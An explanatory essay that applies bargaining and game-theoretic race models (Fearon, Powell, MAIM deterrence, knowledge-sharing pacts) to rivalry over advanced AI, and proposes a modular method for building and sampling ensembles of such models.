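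In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

States can still fail to reach a deal in this range. They may have secret information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both but they cannot trust each other to keep it.

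A large advantage from striking first creates a commitment problem. If A's chance of winning is 0.56 when it attacks first and 0.44 when B does, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting, then A will hold back only if its share is above 0.51, and B only if A's share is below 0.49, so no division satisfies both. Tan's deployment game rests on a similar fear of moving second. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable deals and make other bargaining problems harder to solve.

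### When power is about to shift

A commitment problem can also arise because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, both sides value the periods equally, and a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. The rising side would win a first-period war with probability 0.4. A war in either period reduces the declining side's payoff by 0.05.

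If the declining side attacks now, it wins with probability 0.6 and can expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.15. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer at most all of the first period's prize. In the second period, the rising side will demand as much as it can, leaving the declining side only what it could then expect from a war. If the rising side's chance of winning has grown to 0.9, that is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05.

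| Rising side's later chance of winning | Declining side's payoff from attacking now | Most it can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

The declining side therefore attacks if it expects a rise to 0.9, while a rise to 0.7 leaves room for a deal. Even with a rise to 0.9, both sides would do better under an enforceable agreement than in a war. Suppose war lowers each side's total payoff by 0.05. A division of 0.6 to 0.4 in both periods would give the declining side 1.2 instead of the 1.15 it can expect from war, and the rising side 0.8 instead of 0.75. But nobody could stop the rising side from demanding 0.95 in the second period.

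Neither side has misjudged the other here. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a future attack by its rival. His historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they expected Russia to become much stronger.

The rising side gains nothing from growth that its rival can foresee. If its later chance of winning a war is at most 0.8, it can keep the peace by giving its rival 1.15 over the two periods, which leaves 0.85 for itself. If that chance is higher, war breaks out and the rising side can expect only 0.75. A rising state can therefore have a reason to limit its growth or give up some sources of its new strength.

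The example makes peace easier to sustain because the rising side can give up everything it has in the first period. If domestic politics or the nature of the prize kept the rising side from giving more than 0.7, the declining side would attack whenever it expected the later chance to exceed 0.5.

The threshold also depends on who makes the demands, which in the example, as in Fearon's model, is the rising side. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, however the two sides bargain, war follows when the shift in power is larger than what they would save by not fighting. In the example they would save 0.10, and a war now is worth 0.75 to the rising side, so fighting becomes unavoidable once a later war would be worth more than 0.85 to that side, which means a chance of winning above 0.9. If that chance is between 0.8 and 0.9, the declining side attacks if the rising side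 will make the demands, but can accept peace if it will make them itself. An analyst could vary every number in the example without noticing that it matters who makes the demands.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, because deterring an attack year after year can cost a state more than fighting once to remove the threat. In this account, the burden of arms, which slows the race in Richardson's equations, can be a reason to attack.

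### Sabotage as a preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known application of this kind of reasoning to AI. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear mutual assured destruction.

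*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims in the deterrence argument. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would turn to sabotage to avoid losing its power and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should help bring this about. Someone could accept the descriptive claim and still think the resulting standoff is too dangerous to encourage.

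The two-period example gives some support to the descriptive claim, since the rising side does better by staying below the level that provokes an attack. But this holds only if the rival can foresee the growth and act in time, and if the rising side knows that the rival can.

Sabotage may also bring the declining side much smaller losses than the war in the example. When the rising side's chance was going to reach 0.7, the declining side preferred a deal to war. Preventing that rise would be worth 0.3 to the declining side in the second period. If its losses from sabotage were below 0.3, it could accept the first period's concessions and then sabotage the project. A rising side that expected this would have little reason to make the concessions, so the possibility of such sabotage could upset a deal that would survive the threat of war.

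Fearon returns to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and doubts that AI will shift power enough to matter in this way. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with 7 per cent of the population of the United States, is quite secure against invasion. To remove that threat, an AI-enabled attacker would have to find and disable every weapon in a single operation that it could never rehearse. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its methods at random, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory if missile defences improved. Fearon concludes that a decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive racing or a preemptive attack.

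In the two-period example, this argument implies that the rising side's later chance of winning stays close to its present chance, at least where a state's survival is at stake, and that attacking it costs far more than 0.05. When the later chance is 0.9, small increases in the cost of war don't affect whether the declining side attacks, because they reduce the value of a war now and of a threatened war later by the same amount. But the value of the threat can't fall below zero, so the declining side prefers peace once war costs it more than 0.2. Nuclear retaliation would presumably cost it more than that.

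Fearon and the proponents of MAIM could therefore use the same bargaining model and disagree mainly about its parameters. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, adds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may attack even if no such power is possible.

### Paying a rival with knowledge

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager find that knowledge can sometimes buy off a rival when money cannot. In their model, a leading country and a lagging one decide in each period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both countries. Every discovery brings some income, more if only one country has it, and may be transformative AI. The first country to reach transformative AI receives a reward in every later period, while the other bears a continuing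 loss.

Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. Once the leader reaches transformative AI, it stops sharing. If either breaks the pact, they go back to racing. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader tests anything new.

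If the leader paid in money instead of knowledge, its lead would grow until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would resume racing shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal would fail from the start. This is a commitment problem caused by a shift in power. Payment in knowledge prevents the shift because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. For some parameter values, though, only a deal in money holds.

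The size of the lead determines whether the knowledge pact holds. In one example, both countries keep to it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. When they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a pact.

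Higher stakes can also make a pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's penalty in this example from 4 per period to 1, the pact failed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot model, by contrast, a wider difference between winning and losing only makes racing more tempting. The leader in the knowledge-sharing model can share knowledge in return for safety from a dangerous rival, and it is willing to share more when it has more to lose.

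The pact can sometimes survive without inspections. The laggard might choose not to do research in secret, even if it could, when transformative AI is likely to be far off or failures are very damaging. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule instead. Neither arrangement works for all parameter values.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world case. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The evidence on how well this exchange worked is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons,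 though one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

The laggard in this model can do research or refrain from it, but it cannot sabotage the leader, even though keeping the pact means accepting a lasting loss when transformative AI arrives. Adding an option to attack could change the result, particularly if the countries could tell that the breakthrough was near. They can't in the model, since every discovery is equally likely to be the last.

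### Making a promise of restraint believable

A leader could try to reassure its rival instead of keeping it close. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made such threats easy.

In the two-period example with a rise to 0.9, the declining side needs the whole first-period prize and at least 0.15 in the second period to prefer peace. Without a penalty for breaking its promise, the rising side would leave it 0.05 in the second period, so a penalty of more than 0.10 would be enough. To make the division of 0.6 to 0.4 believable in both periods, the penalty would have to exceed 0.55, because the rising side could demand 0.95 after promising to accept 0.4.

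Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would hurt a dominant state that much. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the state. Spending money in advance to show good faith wouldn't work either. An aggressive state would spend it as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack before it becomes dominant.

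They see more promise in deposits that a state would lose if it broke its word, although the deposits might have to be enormous. A state could also build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help threaten another country's survival. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. Even a sincere promise may not last, since leaders change and power may change their aims.

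Uncertainty makes the task easier. A rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States will obtain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the declining side thinks that the rising side's chance of winning will either jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.4. The most it can expect from peace falls below 1.15 only if it thinks the jump is more than 80 per cent likely. A promise that lowered this estimate from 90 to 70 per cent could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, even though the declining side would still think the jump likely.

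Other proposals would make a rival's success less threatening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, meaning the ability to withstand what a rival's AI might do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for resilience, together with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the two-period example, resilience would lower the rising side's later chance of winning without requiring the declining side to trust anyone's promises.

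### A prize that nobody can divide

Bargaining models assume that rivals have something to divide. If the first state to build superintelligence takes everything, there may be no share that would satisfy the loser, so the range of acceptable deals would seem to be empty.

Fearon accepts that a prize of this kind could in principle explain a war, but thinks it rarely does. States can usually pay each other or make concessions on another issue. Where they can't, they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

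Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize never explains a war by itself. War is already a kind of lottery, but one that destroys some of what is at stake. Suppose A would win with probability 0.4 and fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize's value. War is then worth 0.36 to A and 0.54 to B. A peaceful lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, so both prefer it, even though only one will get the prize.

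A draw for superintelligence would work only if the loser accepted the result, and the loser could instead resume its own research or sabotage the winner's. The winner could promise compensation, but it might soon be powerful enough to ignore the promise. The obstacle to a deal on AI is therefore real, but by Powell's reply it comes from the lack of enforcement rather than from the indivisibility of the prize. An analyst who built one model with an indivisible prize and another with unenforceable promises could easily count the same obstacle twice.

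## How to build and sample an ensemble of race models

Published race models differ in too many respects at once to make a good ensemble, even though collecting them, running each one and comparing the answers would be the quickest way to build one. When Armstrong and colleagues' model of a contest and Stafford and Trager's model of a knowledge-sharing pact lead to different recommendations, the cause could be the timing, the losers' payoffs, the players' information or the option of making a deal. Running the two models again won't show which. Published models can also overlap. For example, a model of an indivisible prize may overlap with a model of unenforceable promises.

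Hydrologists had this problem with models that predict a river's flow from rainfall. In *Framework for Understanding Structural Errors (FUSE)*, Clark, Slater and colleagues (2008) point out that earlier comparisons showed how widely such models disagreed but did much less to explain why, because any two models differed in several interacting parts. They took four existing models apart and recombined the parts, so they could change one part and keep the rest.

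The same approach suits race models. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose a policy question and an outcome that every model can report.
2. List the structural choices as switches.
3. Remove the combinations that make no sense.
4. Translate the shared inputs into each model's own terms.
5. Draw structures first, then parameter values within each structure.
6. Solve every model and keep every equilibrium.
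7. Compare the direction and ranking of the policy effects before their size.

### A question that every model can answer

For example, we could use every family of models to study whether a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the benefits would make disaster less likely, because someone loses in each family and the treaty changes what that player gets. It would be harder to use them all to study how often to inspect laboratories, since most of the models have no inspections.

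A shared outcome is harder to find. The contest model gives a probability of disaster directly. The evolutionary model gives the share of time that teams spend being unsafe, which the analyst can multiply by the risk of a setback. Abraham and colleagues' model gives each country's pace and a cost of acceleration, *c*, but no probability. A cost of 3 could stand for a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 or a 3 per cent chance of losing 100. The countries would behave identically in both cases, but disaster would be ten times as likely in the first, so the analyst has to get the probability from another source.

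The basic bargaining model has no accidents and ends in either a deal or an attack. The analyst could add a stage in which the rivals build AI after making a deal, or could settle for a coarser outcome, such as whether the rivals show restraint. Coarser outcomes allow more models into the ensemble but reveal less about each. The analyst should choose before running any of the models, because afterward it would be easy to pick the outcome on which they happen to agree.

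### Switches and exclusions

A switch is a structural choice with a short list of settings. Four switches are enough to show how fast an ensemble grows:

| Switch | Settings |
|---|---|
| Family | Contest, evolutionary, arms race, bargaining |
| Timing | Players move simultaneously, or in turn |
| Solution concept | Nash equilibrium, risk dominance, imitation |
| Payoff form | The loser gets nothing, gets a share, or suffers a loss |

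These make 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 structures. "Evolutionary" here refers to the race that Han and colleagues describe, with its rounds, setbacks and prize. The solution concept has its own switch because an analyst can solve that race either for Nash equilibria or by imitation.

Some of the 72 structures make no sense because risk dominance, as defined earlier, applies only to symmetric games with two actions. Teams in the contest model choose from a continuous range of safety levels, bargainers choose what to offer, and players who move in turn are not in symmetric positions. So only 6 of the 24 structures that use risk dominance are valid, namely the arms-race and evolutionary models with simultaneous moves, each in three payoff forms. Removing the other 18 leaves 54 structures.

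Clark and colleagues pruned their river models in the same way. They had three designs for the upper layer of soil, four for the lower layer and the flow out of it, three formulas for water draining between the layers and three for surface runoff, which made 108 combinations. One drainage formula depended on the total water in the upper layer, so it suited only designs that treated this layer as a single store. Removing all such mismatches left 79 models.

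Before the run, it is better to exclude only combinations that are incoherent, and to deal with plausibility openly when assigning weights or deciding not to use weights. Dropping a structure before the run gives it a weight of zero, and readers of the results may never learn that it was an option. For example, imitation may seem far-fetched in the arms-race family, because two governments in a single race have few others to imitate, but the combination is coherent and so should stay in the ensemble.

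Every further switch multiplies the number of structures. Adding the three states of information from the contest model would turn 72 structures into 216, and then adding a choice between two rivals and several would make 432, so the analyst has to leave out most conceivable switches. Testing whether a switch matters by flipping it in a few structures takes little work, but it can miss a switch that matters only in combination with another.

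A well-designed single model doesn't remove the need for switches. RAND presents Abraham and colleagues' model as a mathematically neutral way to represent the policy debate over AGI. The model is neutral about payoffs, since people on either side can enter their own estimates. But someone who thinks, as Tan does, that countries decide during the race can't represent that view by changing a number in the one-shot version.

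### Translating the inputs

To run the treaty question in every model, the analyst has to express "the loser gets a share" in each model's terms. In the contest model, the obvious candidate is enmity. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 has these effects on the risk of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
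| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The risk falls in every row, but it falls more than four times as much in the first as in the second, even though the translation so far has only been between models in the contest family.

Enmity also combines payoffs that other models keep separate. If *A* is the payoff for a safe win, *B* the payoff when a rival wins safely and *D* the payoff in a disaster, then enmity equals (*A* − *B*)/(*A* − *D*). With *A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *D* = 0, enmity is 1. Raising *B* to 5, which is roughly what the treaty would do, halves enmity. Lowering *D* to −10 instead also halves it, so the teams respond in exactly the same way, even though no treaty has helped the loser and the disaster is much worse.

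The evolutionary model has no enmity parameter, so the analyst has to represent these two changes separately. The loser's share of the prize already covers a better deal for the loser, but a worse disaster needs a new term, because a setback in this model can't take away more than a team has earned. It is therefore safer to share the underlying payoffs *A*, *B* and *D* across the ensemble, and combine them as each model requires, than to share enmity itself.

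Even the loser's share needs care. In Han and colleagues' early regime, where the prize dominates all other income, suppose that a loser receives a share σ of whatever the winner keeps, as soon as the race ends. Write *q* for *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), the speed of an unsafe team multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. The payoffs between safe and unsafe teams become:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
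|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 2σ*q* |
| **Unsafe** | 2(1 − σ)*q* | *q* |

Safe conduct spreads when the top row has the larger sum, which now requires *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*s*(3 − 4σ)). If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the loser gets nothing, the threshold is 0.78, as before.

An enmity of 0.5, with disaster worth 0, means that the loser gets half as much as the winner. If they divide a fixed prize, the winner gets two-thirds and the loser one-third, and the threshold falls to 0.60. A hasty analyst might instead read 0.5 as half the prize, which puts the threshold at 0.33. At a setback risk of 0.5, the treaty would change nothing under the first reading, but safe conduct would take over under the second. Someone who saw only the final results could easily mistake this difference for a disagreement between model families.

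In Abraham and colleagues' model, this means raising the payoff for finishing second, *B*, from 0 to half of *A*. With *A* = 10 and *x* = 0.25, mutual restraint is then an equilibrium whenever acceleration costs more than 1.25, down from 2.5.

In bargaining models, a guarantee matters only to the extent that it can be enforced. In the two-period example with a rise to 0.9, the declining side attacks because nothing guarantees it more than 0.05 in the second period. If a treaty reliably gave it a third of the second-period prize, it would accept peace in return for about 0.82 of the first-period prize, and the rising side would also do better than in a war. If the treaty could not be enforced, the declining side would still attack. Translating this policy therefore means setting another switch, for whether agreements bind, as well as changing a number.

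The analyst should write down each translation and run the plausible alternatives. Otherwise an arbitrary decision about what "half" means can look like a finding about AI races.

### Drawing structures, then numbers

If the analyst draws structures uniformly from the whole list, a family with many variants can crowd out the rest. After the exclusions, contest models make up 12 of the 54 structures, or 22 per cent. Adding the three states of information to the contest family alone would raise that to 36 of 78, or 46 per cent, without any new evidence that contests are more plausible. Drawing a family first, then a structure within it, and then the parameter values keeps each family's share of the runs independent of how many variants it has. Giving families equal shares is still a choice about weights, but readers can see it.

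The simplest way to sample within a structure is to draw each input at random from its range. Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges more evenly. For 1,000 runs, it divides each input's range into 1,000 slices, uses every slice once, and combines the slices of different inputs at random. The analyst should use the same draws of the shared inputs in every structure. If two structures then give different results on the same draw, the difference comes from the structures or the translation of the inputs, not from chance differences in the sampled values.

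*To Radicalize or to Deradicalize?* (Pruyt and Kwakkel, 2011) takes this approach with models of how activists become extremists. In the simplest model, citizens who are convinced of a growing problem try to persuade others. If few people listen and society changes slowly, the convinced citizens become frustrated and turn to radical action, which cuts them off further from everyone else. A second model separates activists, extremists and terrorists, who affect the system in different ways. Pruyt and Kwakkel then made a variant of each model in which convinced citizens can change their minds, giving four models. They varied 12 inputs over 1,000 Latin hypercube runs, 250 for each model.

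They also ran a full factorial design, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. With four values for each of six inputs, the four models needed 16,384 runs in total. This design makes it easy to map results over the whole range of two inputs, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two more inputs would have taken the total past 260,000.

The simplest model produced two distinct futures. Either nearly everyone became convinced and dealt with the problem, or a small, isolated group stayed frustrated and radical. The model with separate groups gave outcomes spread across the whole range. Pruyt and Kwakkel also mapped where each of the four models did worst on radical action relative to the others. The simplest model did badly where society could reduce the underlying problem only slowly. The model with separate groups did badly where convinced citizens met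 few other people, and the two variants where they met many. A policy aimed at the worst cases in one model could therefore miss those in another.

In 1,190 of the 16,384 runs, radical action ended above the level that Pruyt and Kwakkel used to mark the serious cases. They warn against reading this as a 7 per cent chance. The proportion depends on the ranges and models that the analyst chose, and nobody knows how likely those are. The same warning would apply to a finding that a treaty works in 80 per cent of race-model runs.

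In *Radicalization under deep uncertainty* (2014), Pruyt and Kwakkel used three models, with machine learning to search the results and design policies that adapt to events. They call the models toy cases and say a real application would need a much more diverse set. They report counter-intuitive findings that they say they would have missed without several models, a broad search and machine learning. Since they credit all three together, their study doesn't show how much the additional models contributed.

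### Solving each model and keeping every equilibrium

Many race models have more than one equilibrium, so a program that stops at the first one it finds can give misleading results. The stag hunt from the first section, in which the runner-up receives 2 and acceleration costs 3, has equilibria at mutual restraint and mutual acceleration. It also has a third, in which each country stays at baseline with probability two-thirds. Against a rival that does this, staying at baseline yields 6 with probability two-thirds and 1 otherwise, while accelerating yields 5 or 3 with the same probabilities. Both average 4.33, so neither country gains by changing its strategy. The chance that at least one country accelerates is 0 under mutual restraint, 0.56 in the third equilibrium and 1 under mutual acceleration.

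If the program keeps only one of the three equilibria, the result may depend on where its search began. Averaging them would not help, because the average would not be an equilibrium of the game. The analyst should store all three, along with the runs in which the program found none, and apply any selection rule afterwards, so that changing the rule requires no new runs.

Keeping every equilibrium also changes what counts as a policy effect. Suppose acceleration costs 2 in Abraham and colleagues' model, with *A* = 10 and *x* = 0.25. Without the treaty, the only equilibrium is for both countries to accelerate. With the treaty, that equilibrium remains, but mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The treaty therefore improves the best case but not the worst, and a single number for its effect would hide this.

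### Direction and ranking before size

With the inputs translated and the equilibria stored, the treaty question looks like this across the worked examples:

| Model | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets half as much as the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, no information | Risk of 0.50 | Risk of 0 |
| Contest, private information | Risk of 0.67 | Risk of 0.56 |
| Contest, public information | Risk of 0.67 | Risk of 0.42 |
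| Evolutionary, setback risk of 0.7 | Unsafe conduct spreads | Safe conduct spreads |
| Arms race, cost of 2 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate, or both hold back |
| Bargaining, binding treaty | Attack | Peace |
| Bargaining, unenforced treaty | Attack | Attack |

The effect sizes in this table are hard to compare because a 0.25 fall in risk and a switch from attack to peace are on different scales. Converting them to a common scale would require assumptions about probabilities that some of the models do not contain. The directions of the effects are easier to compare, and in this table the treaty never makes the outcome worse.

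Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact shows the opposite effect. The pact relies on the leader's fear of a race, so in their example a milder penalty for losing made it collapse, and both countries went back to research that could cause failures. An analyst who averaged the effects across all these models would probably still get a favourable number for the treaty. Comparing the directions of the effects first reveals the exception and its mechanism. The analyst can then check whether the real leader is being careful because it is afraid of losing.

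Rankings help when there are several policies to choose from. Suppose three teams compete in the contest model, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1. One policy halves enmity, and another merges two of the teams:

| What each team knows | No policy | Halve enmity | Merge two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Its own capability | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

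Halving enmity does best in every row, by 0.04 to 0.17. Within this model, the analyst can therefore recommend it over a merger without knowing which state of information is right. The ranking does depend on how strong each policy is. If the treaty reduced enmity only to 0.7, it would still beat the merger when capabilities are public (0.65 against 0.67), but the merger would be slightly better in the other two cases.

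### How much of the spread comes from structure

After a run, the analyst may want to know whether the answers differ mainly because the models have different structures or because the inputs have different values. The law of total variance splits the spread into these two parts:

total variance = variance of the family means + average variance within families

In an invented example, four equally weighted families of models have average disaster risks of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Varying the parameters within each family gives a standard deviation of 0.1, so the variance within families is 0.01. The family averages differ from the overall mean of 0.45 by 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25. The variance between families is the average of the squares of these differences, 0.0425. The total variance is therefore 0.0525, of which 81 per cent lies between families.

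The 81 per cent figure depends on the analyst's choice of parameter ranges and family weights, so it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty about AI races is due to structure. If wider parameter ranges had made the standard deviation within each family 0.2, the share between families would have been 52 per cent. With the original ranges, but weight only on the families with means of 0.2 and 0.3, it would have been 20 per cent.

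The contest model shows the same thing with real formulas. With the state of information as the structure, enmity as the parameter, and equal weight on the six risks in the earlier table for two teams, information accounts for 47 per cent of the variance. If the analyst changes the enmity values from 1 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.9, information accounts for 95 per cent, even though the models are the same.

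The remaining 53 per cent in the wider case has two parts. Enmity's average effect across the three states of information makes up 40 per cent of the total, and the other 13 per cent is interaction, because enmity matters more in some states than in others. The two-part formula counts this interaction as variation within structures, so it understates the importance of structure whenever structure determines how strongly a parameter matters. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this problem. Splitting the variance of the policy's effect as well as that of the risk also helps, since models can give very different estimates of how dangerous a race is but similar estimates of what a treaty would change.

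Clark and colleagues found that the importance of structure can vary even when the models and the method stay the same. They gave all 79 river models the same rainfall and evaporation data, tuned each one separately to daily flows from 1980 to 1990, and scored the fit. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow every day. On the French Broad River in North Carolina, the wettest of the twelve basins in their data, most models scored close to 0.8. On the Guadalupe River in Texas, the driest, scores ran from about 0.4 to 0.65. Tuning the parameters could make up for differences in structure on the wet river but not on the dry one, where they judged the choice of structure to be as important as the choice of parameters.

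Because the models were modular, Clark and colleagues could also look for the part that made some perform better than others. About 70 per cent of the total error on the Guadalupe came from ten days of heavy rain. The models that performed best on those days were the ones in which the area of waterlogged ground depended on water stored in the lower layer of soil. Clark and colleagues had no measurements to check whether this relationship was realistic, and they suspected it might be compensating for a process that all 79 models lacked.

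The 79 model structures also tended to err together, with most too high or most too low on the same days, so they did not provide 79 independent estimates. Clark and colleagues offer several explanations, including faulty input data and weaknesses that all the models shared. Recombining the parts of four race models would carry the same risk, because a mechanism missing from all four would be missing from every combination.

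Race modellers can copy the modular design, but they cannot copy the tuning step because they have no record of past AI races to fit. *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling* (Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia, 2011) treats the abundance of river models as a sign that scientists poorly understand the processes involved, and recommends handling rival models as hypotheses. *FUSE in a nutshell*, the documentation of the current software, describes how its design lets researchers add modules and coordinate development across the field. With a similar tool for AI races, a researcher could contribute one new setting for a switch, and others could see at once what it changed in every existing structure.

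### What exists for AI

No published study seems to have run contest, arms-race, evolutionary and bargaining models side by side on a question about AI. The nearest example is probably Root's sequence of games between the United States and China, which changes the structure from one game to the next. But each game builds on the one before, with the same two players throughout, so the sequence doesn't test the structural changes in other combinations. For example, it can't show what would happen if the last game kept its accumulating dangers but dropped the wonder weapons of the earlier ones.

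A 2026 proposal for exploratory modelling in AI governance in general calls for open-source software, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it, that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios so that think tanks could find out where their plans fail. The scenarios would cover events such as a blockade of Taiwan and how governments and chipmakers might respond. The software would test policies against these events, but the proposal does not specify rival game-theoretic structures. It also includes a warning that if many organisations rely on the same base model, they may all overlook the same thing.

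*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for limiting catastrophic risk. Human players can try moves that no modeller has listed, so such games are a good source of new switches. But 43 sessions are too few to cover each of the 54 structures above even once, and the organisers cannot replay a session with the same people and beliefs while changing only the timing.

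## Treating the solution concept as an uncertain input

Nash equilibrium and risk dominance can give different answers about the same stag hunt, and other solution concepts add to the disagreement. Suppose two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between restraint and racing:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

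What the analyst predicts depends on the rule:

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Both restrain, or both race |
| Risk dominance | Both race |
| Level-1 reasoning | Both race |
| Quantal response | Both usually race, but if mistakes are rare, both may usually restrain |
| Binding bargain | Both restrain |

This is another stag hunt, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, along with a third in which each country restrains with probability two-thirds. Against a rival equally likely to restrain or race, restraint averages 2 and racing averages 2.5, so racing is risk-dominant. If the countries could sign an enforceable agreement, they would agree on restraint, which gives each its highest possible payoff.

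Level-k reasoning describes players who think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player does what is best against level-0, a level-2 player does what is best against level-1, and so on. If level-0 countries choose at random, a level-1 country races, and a level-2 country races because it expects level-1 countries to race, but if level-0 countries keep to an existing pact, every higher level does too.

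If level-0 players choose uniformly at random, level-1 reasoning and risk dominance select the same action in every symmetric two-action game, because both compare the actions' average payoffs against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either one. An ensemble that includes both as separate evidence for racing therefore counts the same calculation twice.

Quantal response allows for mistakes. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. In the usual version, a country restrains with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*Δ)), where Δ is its expected gain from restraining instead of racing and *m* measures how precisely it responds to payoffs. If the rival restrains with probability *q*, then Δ is 3*q* − 2. In equilibrium, both countries restrain with the same probability *q*. At *m* = 1, the only solution is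 for each to restrain 20 per cent of the time. Once *m* exceeds about 3.1, there are three solutions. At *m* = 4, the countries may restrain 98 per cent of the time, almost never, or at a rate in between.

Now let one country move first and the other see its choice. The second country will match the first, because matching restraint gives it 4 rather than 3, and matching racing gives it 2 rather than 0. The first country foresees this and restrains. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even points it never does reach. Nash equilibrium alone still allows both to race. If the second country plans to race whatever happens, the first does best to race as well. Subgame perfection rules this out, because the second country would not carry out its plan after seeing restraint.

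### Pacing a rival

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and either can pause and resume. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* less than 1. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, is zero unless the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

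Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov-perfect equilibria, in which a firm's choice depends only on the current state (the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold). No firm can gain by changing its strategy, whatever the state. The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, firms whose capabilities both equal the threshold advance together at speed *g*. If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader decides when, if ever, to wait.

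The cutoffs between these patterns are easiest to derive when the hazard has the same value λ at any distance above the threshold. If firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)), so pacing is worth more when λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

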